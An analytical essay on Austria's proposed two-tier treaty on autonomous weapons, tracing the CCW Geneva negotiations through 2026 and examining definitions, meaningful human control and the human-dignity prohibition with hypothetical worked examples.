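# What Austria wants a treaty on autonomous weapons to prohibit and regulate

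## Austria's proposal and its case for new binding law

Austria wants a legally binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and those that pick out and attack people in a way that violates human dignity. The treaty would also regulate all other autonomous weapons so that people keep meaningful control over their use. Diplomats call this combination of prohibition and regulation the two-tier approach.

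In 2024, Austria described autonomous weapons systems to the UN Secretary-General as those that, once activated, will "select targets and apply force without further human intervention". Fersen (2026), in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz*, cites examples already in service from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), including air and missile defence and the systems on tanks that shoot down incoming projectiles. In automatic mode, a missile defence battery needs a crew only to switch it on. Its sensors and software then determine which incoming object to fire at and when. Many such systems follow simple fixed rules and contain no artificial intelligence. Austria has not proposed to ban them as a class. A battery that fires only at missiles, stands in a known place and is understood by its crew would most naturally fall among the weapons Austria wants to regulate.

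The talks on a treaty take place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted this framework treaty in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that its rules are in five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers or explosive remnants of war. Rules on autonomous weapons would form a sixth protocol. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

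Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, dates the debate to 2013. Since 2017 it has taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which is a meeting of state delegations despite its name. In 2023 the parties told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant that the delegations were to draft the content of possible rules and leave for later whether those rules would be binding. The successive drafts are called the rolling text.

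The relevant law is international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. It requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions when they attack.

In 2018, Austria joined Brazil and Chile in proposing a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of lethal autonomous weapons. Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023), submitted to the Group that March, already contains three conditions for human control and the two prohibitions in nearly their present form. The 2024 submission to the Secretary-General adds the definition and further rules on data, training and security. Austria (2025) made its fullest legal argument in May 2025, at informal consultations of the General Assembly in New York.

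Austria also hosted a conference on the subject in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, with more than 1,000 participants and delegates from 144 states. Forty states have associated themselves with the Chair's summary. Earlier in April, the Austrian Parliament adopted an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a binding instrument, which may help explain why Austria's position outlasted a change of foreign minister.

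### Which weapons the treaty would cover

The Group's mandate covers "lethal" autonomous weapons systems, but Austria has dropped the word "lethal". Humanitarian law protects civilians against injury as well as death, so it gives no reason to single out weapons that kill. Panama's delegate made the same argument on 31 August 2026, the first day of the Group's last session, and added that the law also protects civilian objects. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the intervention.

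The Group had found a compromise before that session. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, keeps "lethal" in the name but still covers a system if its users can employ it merely to injure people or damage objects. In the final week, the dispute resumed over a proposal to insert "with lethal force" into the main sentence. The United Nations transcript of 1 September records Israel and Greece in favour. Belgium objected that the words might exclude weapons with no inherent capacity to kill, such as cyber weapons. Norway and Canada preferred just "force".

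On the last day, the Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record an understanding that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers built it for, according to the United Nations transcript. That reading covers a weapon that can kill but on a given day only wounds. If lethality counts as part of the capability, however, it would not cover a weapon that cannot kill at all. Austria's definition avoids this problem because it does not mention lethality.

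Austria also wants the definition to be technology-neutral, meaning that it should depend on what a weapon does, not on its hardware or software. Its delegates said in New York that the future development of these weapons is hard to predict. A definition tied to machine learning would also leave out existing weapons, such as missile defence systems, that choose their targets by fixed rules.

Austria also favours a broad definition that can cover systems whose components are in different places. Suppose a drone carries the explosive, a second aircraft carries the camera, and a server hundreds of kilometres away runs the program that matches images to targets. Although none of the three is an autonomous weapon on its own, together they select a target and apply force without a person intervening. A definition applied only to the drone would not cover this combined system.

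On this point the Geneva draft is fairly close to Austria's position. It describes "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", which does not require the parts to share a single housing. In the last week delegations considered replacing "functionally integrated" with "operate together". South Africa liked the change because it thought the new wording would accommodate weapons that work as part of a broader set of systems, while Israel liked it because it had found the old phrase ambiguous and potentially too broad.

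The two definitions also list different functions. Austria's has two, selecting a target and applying force to it, while the Geneva draft covers a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target". The "and" means that a system must be able to do all three. A machine that selects a target has normally identified it first, but a human analyst or a separate intelligence system might identify the possible targets and leave the weapon only to choose among them and fire. A state could then argue that the weapon performs only two of the three functions and falls outside the Geneva draft, although Austria's definition would cover it. Delegations were still disputing the phrase in September. Israel wanted components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage. The United Kingdom, Norway, Canada and Japan wanted "can", so that the capability would be enough, and the Chair's wording,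 "is capable of", reflected their position.

The September characterisation excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Austria could accept this in principle, because a person has selected the targets. Ireland's delegate called the clause a loophole, because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. China, by contrast, argued that a requirement to fix the moment of engagement would bring in many weapons that are not autonomous. Armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, it said, and their operators cannot know that moment in advance.

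Norway offered the most concrete reading, in which a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group but enemy combatants scattered over the battlefield are not. In den Bosch's recorded understanding is similar. The personnel must have determined the grouping themselves, and a category within which the system picks its own targets does not qualify. This reading favors Austria, but it is a Chair's statement, and a future negotiator can try to reject it. The rest of the proposal depends heavily on this point because a prohibition covers only the weapons inside the definition. A state that cannot defeat a rule outright may still be able to weaken it by narrowing the definition.

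### Why Austria thinks existing law falls short

Austria conceded at the New York consultations that international law already applies in full to autonomous weapons, and said that a weapon that cannot comply is "ipso facto prohibited". States in Geneva also agree that the law applies in full. Austria's case for a new treaty must therefore be that existing law gives people too little guidance on how to follow it.

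Austria wants new law partly because states wrote humanitarian law for humans. Its rules depend on someone who can judge whether the person ahead is a civilian, or a combatant who is surrendering, when the answer can change in seconds. They do not specify how to divide that judgement between an officer who activates a weapon in the morning and a program that picks the target in the afternoon. Austria fears that, without an agreed answer, militaries will settle the question through practice and create "facts on the ground". Its ambassador in Geneva, Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, described the Group's draft as translating humanitarian law's key principles into the realities of autonomous warfare.

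A second difficulty is that states already read the same law differently. Austria told the New York meeting that delegations differ significantly in their notions of "control" and of its core elements, such as "predictability". At the September session, for example, Bangladesh's delegate held that human control should not end with defining a category of targets but should extend to the specific targets. Four days later, Türkiye stated that references to control and human judgement create no new standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. These positions are not quite contradictory, but it would be hard to build one drone that satisfied both.

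The divergence also affects legal reviews, the checks that a state carries out before it adopts a new weapon. Austria supports such reviews but argues that their effectiveness depends on how specific the rules are. If the test is whether people can "control" a weapon's effects, and two governments define control differently, their lawyers can review the same drone in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. The duty to conduct reviews also varies between states. Türkiye stressed that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

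Austria also wants a treaty to address matters beyond battlefield rules, including ethics, human rights law, the spread of these weapons to armed groups and the danger of an accountability gap. Kmentt concedes that the Geneva process leaves out several of these because it focuses on humanitarian law, and that the CCW lacks members in parts of the world. Austria therefore also works through the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. When it introduced a new draft resolution there in October 2025, it said that 166 states had supported the previous one (Austria, 2025).

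*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia, among others, reject the case for new binding law because they consider existing laws sufficient. Russia's delegate elaborated at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and expects autonomous weapons to have large advantages under humanitarian law. It agrees that human control is important for compliance, but would let each state decide the specific forms and methods of control.

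Russia and Austria disagree mainly about that last clause. Both say that humans must stay in control, but Russia accepts that states will ensure this in different ways, while Austria considers such variation dangerous. Its delegate warned the same meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. The objection still has some force, because a treaty that merely required "meaningful human control" would give states another phrase to interpret differently. Austria's argument therefore works only if the treaty is more precise than the law it supplements and sets limits that a reviewer can check.

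Austria answers the objection that new rules are unnecessary by pointing to earlier weapons treaties. Many disarmament treaties spell out how the general rules of humanitarian law apply to one technology, and some prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Under the CCW, for example, states adopted a protocol against blinding lasers in 1995, long after the general rule against unnecessary suffering came into force. Austria also cites the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW.

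I find no good reply to this in the Russian or American position as far as redundancy goes.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. An inspector can recognise a mine or a laser, but autonomy is a way of operating, and a drone may look the same whether the function is on or off. States are also withdrawing from the older treaties. Austria told the General Assembly in October 2025 that it was deeply concerned about these withdrawals, and Le Poidevin links the recent European departures from the mine ban to Russian threats.

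### From the September text to the November mandate

The Group adopted its set of elements by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The text characterises the weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them, requires control and human judgement, and covers risk reduction and responsibility. The Group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue.

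In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result", but Austria's delegate described the level of ambition as "quite below our expectations". The delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia pushed to weaken the text. Austria nonetheless accepted the elements as a solid basis and asked for a mandate to negotiate, arguing that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Türkiye, by contrast, had already said that the Group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

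In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new protocol. Their plan gave an expert group 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and required it to deliver a draft protocol that year. The proposal contained no prohibitions of its own. It would have had negotiators build on the September elements, so Austria would still have had to get its two bans agreed in the negotiations.

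The Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November. Russian objections blocked the negotiating mandate that most states wanted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not carry legal obligations. Any single party can therefore still hold up both the content of the rules and their legal force. The September elements remain the only wording on which all 128 parties have agreed. The talks will run until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

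Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the result "disappointing" and said it did not reflect the urgency of the matter. She said Austria had fought for a stronger negotiating position and would keep working to regulate autonomous weapons. Her remarks appear in Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026), a report from the Emirati news agency WAM.

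## Prohibiting weapons that people cannot understand, predict or control

All weapons sometimes have effects their users don't expect, so a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects needs a test for how much uncertainty is too much. Austria proposed a test with three conditions in its 2023 working paper and wrote that a system that cannot meet all three "should be prohibited".

The conditions apply to the people who authorise the use of a weapon, usually commanders rather than engineers. They must have an "adequate functional understanding" of the system. They must know what will make it apply force, including what could make it do so by mistake, and be able to trace the outcome back to human agency. They do not have to know how the software works internally. For example, the crew of a missile defence battery should know which friendly aircraft the system could misidentify as an incoming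 missile, but does not need to understand the signal processing.

They must also assess where and when the system will operate. Using a sensor that reacts to the heat of a large engine may be acceptable on a desert front but reckless beside a motorway.

Finally, they must limit how long the system runs, how large an area it covers and how many times it can strike. Austria gives no figures, but the limits must be tight enough for people to make informed judgements about the likely outcome. The same people must be able to readjust, interrupt or deactivate the system if it would otherwise operate outside the situation they assessed.

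Austria's 2024 submission to the Secretary-General changed "should be prohibited" to "must be prohibited", the verb Austria had already used in 2023 for its ban on violating human dignity. It also added limits on the types of targets to the other limits. The three conditions, which were the test for the ban in 2023, now describe how to achieve meaningful human control, which is the purpose of regulating all the other weapons. The ban has only its general wording about effects that people cannot adequately explain, predict or sufficiently control.

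### Why machine learning strains the first condition

If a weapon follows fixed rules, someone can write down what triggers it, such as any object above a certain speed on a course towards the ship. In machine learning, developers show a program many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the developers' answers, so nobody writes down the resulting rule. A program trained on pictures of tanks may have learned to recognise the shape of a turret or the churned mud around the tracks. Testers can measure how often it errs on pictures like the ones they have. Austria's condition more or less requires a list of every input that would cause an unintended attack, which testers cannot produce for such a program.

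Pakistan (2023) made a related point in a working paper, adding that the speed at which these weapons act makes their behaviour even less predictable. If a system also keeps learning after its release, it is no longer the version that was tested. Austria told the New York consultations in 2025 that states had not sufficiently discussed where to limit learning during operations.

Networks cause a similar difficulty. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari examines the phrase "operating together", which the Group adopted in September to describe the parts of an autonomous weapon. In a network of sensors and launchers, the sensor that first picks up a target and the program that confirms it may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to know in advance which combination will make up the weapon. Austria, which wants the treaty to cover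 such dispersed systems, would have to explain how a commander can understand a weapon whose parts are not fixed when it is authorised.

The condition does not amount to a ban on machine learning. The word "adequate" could allow a commander to use a weapon whose tested error rate in a particular environment is known, provided the commander uses it only there. On that reading, though, people who know less about what triggers a weapon have to rely more on limits on its use.

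### A hypothetical radar-hunting munition

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a munition circles over an area and dives at the first radar whose signal matches that of an air defence unit. The area contains one genuine target and, on average, one civilian emitter per 200 square kilometres, perhaps a harbour or weather radar, that the munition cannot distinguish from the target. A search area of 20 square kilometres therefore contains an average of 0.1 civilian look-alikes, and one of 2,000 square kilometres contains 10.

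Suppose the look-alikes are scattered at random across the area and the munition is equally likely to meet any matching emitter first. If λ is the average number of look-alikes in the area, the chance that there is at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), and the chance that the munition hits the genuine target is (1 − e^(−λ))/λ.

| | 20 km² | 2,000 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of civilian look-alikes | 0.1 | 10 |
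| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| Chance that the strike hits a civilian emitter | about 5% | about 90% |

The commander understands the munition equally well in both cases. The staff know what triggers it and which civilian emitters would trigger it by mistake, so both uses can meet the first condition.

The two cases begin to differ in the assessment of context. For the small area, the staff can listen for emissions before launch to find out whether a look-alike is present. If they find none and the flight is short, the risk falls well below 5%. For the large area, they would have to locate about ten emitters, some of which might be on ships or switched off for part of the day, and keep that information current for hours.

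The small box limits where the munition can search. The wide search is not limited enough unless the staff can keep the munition out of the area around each civilian emitter. A radio link for recalling the munition helps only if somebody notices in time that it has turned towards the wrong radar.

In one respect the wide search is the more predictable of the two, because the staff can be almost certain that civilian emitters are present and that the munition will probably hit one. But they have no way to prevent it. A treaty that required only predictable effects would not cover this case, so Austria also needs the word "controlled".

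Limiting the search to a small area helps because people must first find out roughly where the target is, and because it becomes practical to check what else is there. It does not make the munition better at telling radars apart. If a commander covered the whole 2,000 square kilometres with a hundred small search boxes and checked none of them beforehand, the boxes would together still contain ten look-alikes on average.

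Austria's other limits serve different purposes. With a cap of one strike, the wide search destroys at most one civilian radar, where a large enough batch of munitions might destroy all ten, but that strike is no more likely to hit the correct target. Limits on the type of target deal mainly with objects whose status changes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The munition in the example already meets that restriction, since its intended target is a military radar, but it would still hit the harbour radar by mistake.

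### Which weapons fall under the ban

The 2023 test seems to make regulation unnecessary, because if Austria bans every system that fails the three conditions, every remaining system is already under control.

The word "cannot" limits the ban to systems with which no user, however careful, could meet the conditions. One example would be a munition that rewrites its own list of targets in flight, with no limits on what it may add and no way to switch it off. The radar munition is not banned, because it can meet the conditions over 20 square kilometres, though it fails them over 2,000. Regulation then has to keep its users to the small area. The advocacy group Article 36 made much the same distinction in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), where it wanted to rule out any weapon "or practice in the use of force" that lacks meaningful human control. The wide radar search is a practice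 of this sort.

Read literally, however, "cannot" might leave the ban covering almost no weapons. Almost any weapon would pass the test if released over empty ocean with five minutes of fuel. A manufacturer could cite that use to argue that people can understand, predict and control the weapon.

Singapore's delegate mentioned a possible remedy at the September session, though for a different purpose. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate noted that the ICRC's legal commentaries accept assessing a weapon's effects by its normal, intended or expected use. Under that standard, a munition built to roam over thousands of square kilometres for days would fail even if a test range could contain it. Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2024 submission includes such a standard, and negotiators would probably have to add one.

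They would also have to decide whose abilities count. An army with a current map of civilian emitters may be able to control the radar munition in places where an army without one cannot. A ban on a type of weapon applies to both armies alike, so such differences belong in the rules on use.

Austria's 2024 arrangement avoids the circularity by attaching the three conditions to regulation. But this leaves a lawyer reviewing a new weapon with little to apply under the ban except the words "adequately" and "sufficiently". The 2023 version, combined with a standard of normal use, would give the lawyer more to check.

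### Objections to "meaningful" and to "control"

Opponents of a treaty are not the only ones who complain that "meaningful" is vague. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) told the Group that without clearer requirements, states might resort to "nominal human control", in which a person is present but changes nothing. Austria's three conditions only partly answer this concern, because they contain the terms "adequate" and "to the extent necessary", which are also vague.

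Some of that flexibility is unavoidable. A treaty that capped the search area at 20 square kilometres would be needlessly strict in a desert with no civilian radars and too loose beside a busy port. Humanitarian law already bans "excessive" civilian harm without setting a number. Under Austria's conditions, a reviewer would at least know to ask for a description of the triggers, an assessment of the area and the limits that follow from it.

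The United States objects to the idea of control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, explains the American argument that humanitarian law already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinguishing civilians, weighing harm and taking precautions. On this view, fixed standards of control could weaken armed forces against adversaries who follow none, and people remain responsible in any case. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary. A defensive system that shoots down drones may need less real-time human input than a munition circling over a city.

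Austria could accept that last comparison. Its conditions also set different limits for different weapons and places, so the complaint about a single rigid threshold mostly does not apply to them. The point about adversaries is harder to dismiss, because a commander who does not know where the enemy radar is may have to forgo the wide search that a less scrupulous opponent would launch.

In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Draft articles that the United States and several partners submitted to the CCW GGE (2023) had used similar language. They would have required combatants who rely on autonomous functions to do so in good faith, in light of the information available at the time, and with due diligence. Good faith depends on what a person honestly believes. A commander who sends the radar munition over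 2,000 square kilometres, sincerely believing that there are no civilian emitters there, has acted in good faith. "Care" would add some duty to check, but neither requirement would oblige anyone to limit the area or keep a means of calling the munition back. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, many delegations rejected the American phrase as too weak to protect civilians.

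Some states also object that "control" is not a term of existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied in March that states should ask whether the safeguards meet present-day challenges, not whether the words have appeared before. At the September session, the ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but replied that it does require people to control the weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, since they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. This looks like the better argument, because a soldier cannot control a shell after firing it but is still responsible for where it was aimed and what stood nearby.

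There is also the practical objection that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully. Singapore raised it in September against a proposal that people should remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout a system's operation. Austria's similar requirement is narrower, since people must be able to interrupt a system only if continued operation would take it outside the situation they assessed. A crew that can switch off its air defence battery when an airliner approaches would seem to meet this requirement, even without a veto over each shot.

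Human Rights Watch (2025) goes further, arguing that people should exercise control at the time of attack and not long before, because civilians move and the balance between military gain and civilian harm changes as they do. A kill switch helps only if the operator has time to use it. Austria's wording allows a judgement made at launch to stand for as long as the situation holds, so the time limit matters a great deal. If staff check the target area at dawn and the munition is still circling at noon, somebody may since have switched on a mobile weather radar there, which the munition might attack.

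### What the Geneva text keeps

The December 2025 draft came fairly close to Austria's conditions. GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to ensure it. Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and it should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The main difference was that the draft said states *should* take these measures, whereas Austria's conditions are requirements that a weapon has to meet.

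In the last week the Chair changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old order suggested continuous supervision of a running system. In its view, people can also exercise judgment through the design, the settings and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the Group to attach "human" to both words. The worry is understandable, since "control" alone could mean a limit that a manufacturer has programmed into the weapon and no commander has thought about. Greece had preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

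Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were optional. Bangladesh objected that expressions such as "can limit" made safeguards optional. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary as a minimum, and noted that they reflect how armed forces already use weapons, including autonomous ones. Canada, contrary to Austria's test, held that the measures were neither obligatory nor cumulative. By then the Chair's proposal no longer included the limit on the number of engagements, which the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted restored.

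The text adopted on 4 September kept the new phrase and measures for exercising control and judgement, according to In den Bosch's presentation in the United Nations transcript. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This is the most damaging change for Austria, because those four words expressed most of its first condition. The part on reducing risks still covers some of that condition, since it requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Belgium had told the Group in March that military commanders themselves demand "predictable and controllable effects", according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

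The September text does not make lack of human control a separate ground for prohibition. The December 2025 draft prohibited weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. It treated human control separately, as a means of complying with the law. The adopted text follows the same logic and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

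The difference from Austria's position may be small for a single attack. The December wording would probably have forbidden the wide radar search, since the staff cannot limit its effects to the military target. The difference is larger when a state wants a whole type of weapon banned. Under the September approach, the state must show that nobody could use the weapon lawfully. Under Austria's 2023 test, it would only need to show that the people authorising the weapon's use could not meet one of the three conditions.

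## Prohibiting weapons that target people in violation of human dignity

Austria also wants to ban systems that pick out and attack people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth" of human beings. After the words "as well as", the proposed rule also mentions violations of the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. Unlike the ban on uncontrollable weapons, which applies whatever they attack, this ban covers only attacks on people. It could apply even to a weapon that meets all three conditions for control. Austria used the ban's wording in its 2023 working paper and repeated it word for word in 2024 and 2025.

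A weapon of this kind finds people using a target profile, a stored description of what to attack. The profile might be a heat source of human size, or a standing figure holding something long and thin. Automated Decision Research's *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), a briefing paper from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, explains that the weapon fires if the sensor data match the profile and otherwise does not. The commander who switched it on does not know which individual it will hit, or when. If the profile instead describes a tank, the people inside are not the target, although the strike will probably kill them.

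### Two readings of the qualifier

The words "in a manner that violates" can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, a machine that selects a person as a target always violates that person's dignity, so the ban covers every anti-personnel autonomous weapon and the words only give the reason for it. On the narrow reading, the ban covers only the worst cases, and the others are left to regulation.

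Suppose an army installs a sentry gun in a fenced border strip that no civilian can enter, and the gun broadcasts a warning before it fires. Another army sends a drone into a town to attack anyone who looks like a man of military age. The broad reading bans both weapons. The narrow one surely bans the drone, but a government could argue that the sentry gun respects people's dignity because it gives them a fair chance to turn back.

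Much of what Austria says supports the broad reading. At the New York consultations in 2025, Austria called it "highly questionable" to reduce humans to data points and so to objects. Any target profile for people does this. Austria also said that humans must make life-and-death decisions and cannot delegate them to machines. At the Vienna conference in April 2024, Alexander Schallenberg, then foreign minister, asked that the decision about "who lives and who dies" stay in the hands of humans. Automated Decision Research lists Austria among the states that have proposed to prohibit systems designed or used to target humans. Phillips describes Austria as the first Western democracy to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it did in 2018.

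Yet in the same New York remarks, Austria asked for more detailed discussion of the "rules and limits" that anti-personnel systems need, which would be unnecessary if those systems were banned outright. Austria also said that using autonomous weapons "risks" violating dignity, and that a system could hardly assess a person's status correctly "without meaningful human control". Both statements suggest that some ways of targeting people might be acceptable.

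The wording supports the narrow reading because treaty lawyers normally assume that every phrase has some effect, and on the broad reading the qualifier has none. The phrase "as well as" may narrow the rule further. Read literally, it limits the prohibition to weapons that violate human dignity and also violate either the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. Austria probably meant the three as overlapping descriptions of one wrong, but a government defending its sentry gun would not have to accept that interpretation.

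So Austria's reasons support a complete ban, but its text suggests a partial one. Austria has not explained this ambiguity. It may be deliberate, because it lets states that dislike these weapons support the sentence without deciding how many they would give up.

The ICRC's proposal avoids this ambiguity. In August 2026 it asked the Group to prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. Human Rights Watch and Automated Decision Research also want an unqualified ban on systems that target people. Under all these proposals, a lawyer reviewing a weapon would ask what its target profile describes, which is a question of fact. Under Austria's rule, the lawyer would also have to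 decide whether the manner of attack offends human dignity, and two honest lawyers could easily disagree about that. This is awkward for Austria because its main argument for a treaty is that states interpret existing law too differently.

### The argument from dignity

Austria's ethical case is scattered over several statements. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The decision to kill a person calls for moral judgement, in addition to a check that the law allows the attack.
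2. A machine has neither judgement nor empathy. It compares data with a profile.
3. A person whom a machine kills on that basis has been treated as an object.
4. Humans therefore may not hand the decision to a machine.

The claim about moral judgement is easy to overlook because the law of war lets soldiers kill enemy combatants without assessing them individually. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described seeing an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law would have permitted Orwell to shoot, but he did not, because a man in that state was visibly a fellow creature. A machine that recognised enemy soldiers perfectly would still have shot him.

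Austria warns that distance from the battlefield and an emphasis on speed and scale could prevent "moral judgement or even restraint". It also treats dignity as partly a matter of procedure, in that anyone who takes a life has to consider how the decision was made as well as whether the result was lawful. Its 2024 submission therefore asks that an operator be able to assess the foreseeable effects of an attack "on a legal and moral basis".

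Austria may be wrong to assume that machines must always lack judgement. Software can already produce sensible answers to many moral questions, and a future weapon might be programmed to spare the man with the trousers. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser doubted that anyone could write moral judgement down as rules, and argued that even a machine that made the right decisions would not be acting for the right reasons. On this view, the dignity argument does not depend on the limits of engineering, but it is harder to test, because nothing a machine did could count against it.

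Armies can also reduce people to data points without using autonomous weapons. For example, they can use software to compile lists of suspected fighters from phone records and similar data, and then ask an officer to approve each name. If the officer really chooses the target, the weapon that carries out the strike is not autonomous in Austria's sense, and the rule does not cover it. The objection about data points must therefore be mainly that no human makes a decision about the person. If so, it applies to the sentry gun as much as to the drone, and it supports the ICRC's version of the ban.

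### The Martens Clause and the 1868 declaration

Austria links this ethical argument to law through two old texts. One is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which European governments renounced explosive bullets lighter than 400 grams because these aggravated the wounds of men who were already out of action. Austria quotes its stated aim of settling where "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity". The declaration is a good precedent for banning a weapon on grounds of humanity before it becomes common, but a weaker one for a ban based on dignity. Its signatories chose a limit that anyone could check by weighing a bullet, and they objected to the wound itself. A bullet from an autonomous weapon need not wound anyone differently from a soldier's bullet.

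The other text is the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under the clause, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases no treaty covers. Austria concludes that these principles have to be taken into account for any new military technology, and has copied two of them into its prohibition.

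The American lawyer Michael Schmitt rejected this use of the clause in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He argued that the clause is a safeguard for gaps in the law, and that existing treaties and customary rules on weapons and attacks leave few. Human Rights Watch replied in *Heed the Call* (2018) that the clause does apply, because no existing treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice gives Human Rights Watch's position some support. The court called the clause an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology, though it did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances.

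Austria does not have to win this dispute, because it wants states to write a new prohibition, which they can do whether or not the Martens Clause already contains one. The prohibition is difficult to draft, however. The clause usually appears in a treaty's preamble, as it does in the CCW. ABILA (2026), the American branch of the International Law Association, proposes putting it in the preamble of another convention, and notes that a treaty's object and purpose guide the reading of ambiguous language. Austria would move the clause's words into the operative rule, where states would have to use them to decide which weapons an army may own.

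"Public conscience" is particularly hard to apply in this way. Campaigners cite opinion polls in which majorities in many countries oppose autonomous weapons. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that Americans became markedly more willing to develop such weapons when told that other countries or armed groups might do so. A ban that rests on public conscience could therefore weaken when others seem likely to develop the weapons, which is also when states most want them.

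### Recognising who may be attacked

Austria also has an argument that does not depend on dignity. A weapon that attacks people must use sensors and statistics to distinguish those it may attack from those it may not. Humanitarian law protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. It also protects combatants who are *hors de combat*, meaning they have surrendered, been captured or been disabled by wounds. Austria points out that whether someone is protected depends on context and can change quickly.

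When few people in an area are fighters, a large share of the people that even accurate software flags as fighters can be civilians. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, 20 are fighters. Drone software that classifies 99% of each group correctly would flag about 20 fighters and about 10 of the 980 civilians. If the drone attacked everyone flagged, about one in three of those attacked would be a civilian. At 99.9% accuracy, the share would fall to about one in twenty.

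Better software therefore helps a great deal with this kind of error, but it helps less when the difference between two people is not visible. A shepherd and a fighter who both carry rifles may look identical from the air, and a soldier might tell them apart only by knowing that shepherds in that valley carry rifles against wolves. A wounded soldier who lies still with a weapon underneath him may be dying or taking aim. Automated Decision Research cites a warning by Gerard Quinn, a UN special rapporteur, that a weapon may be unable to determine whether an assistive device makes a disabled person a threat.

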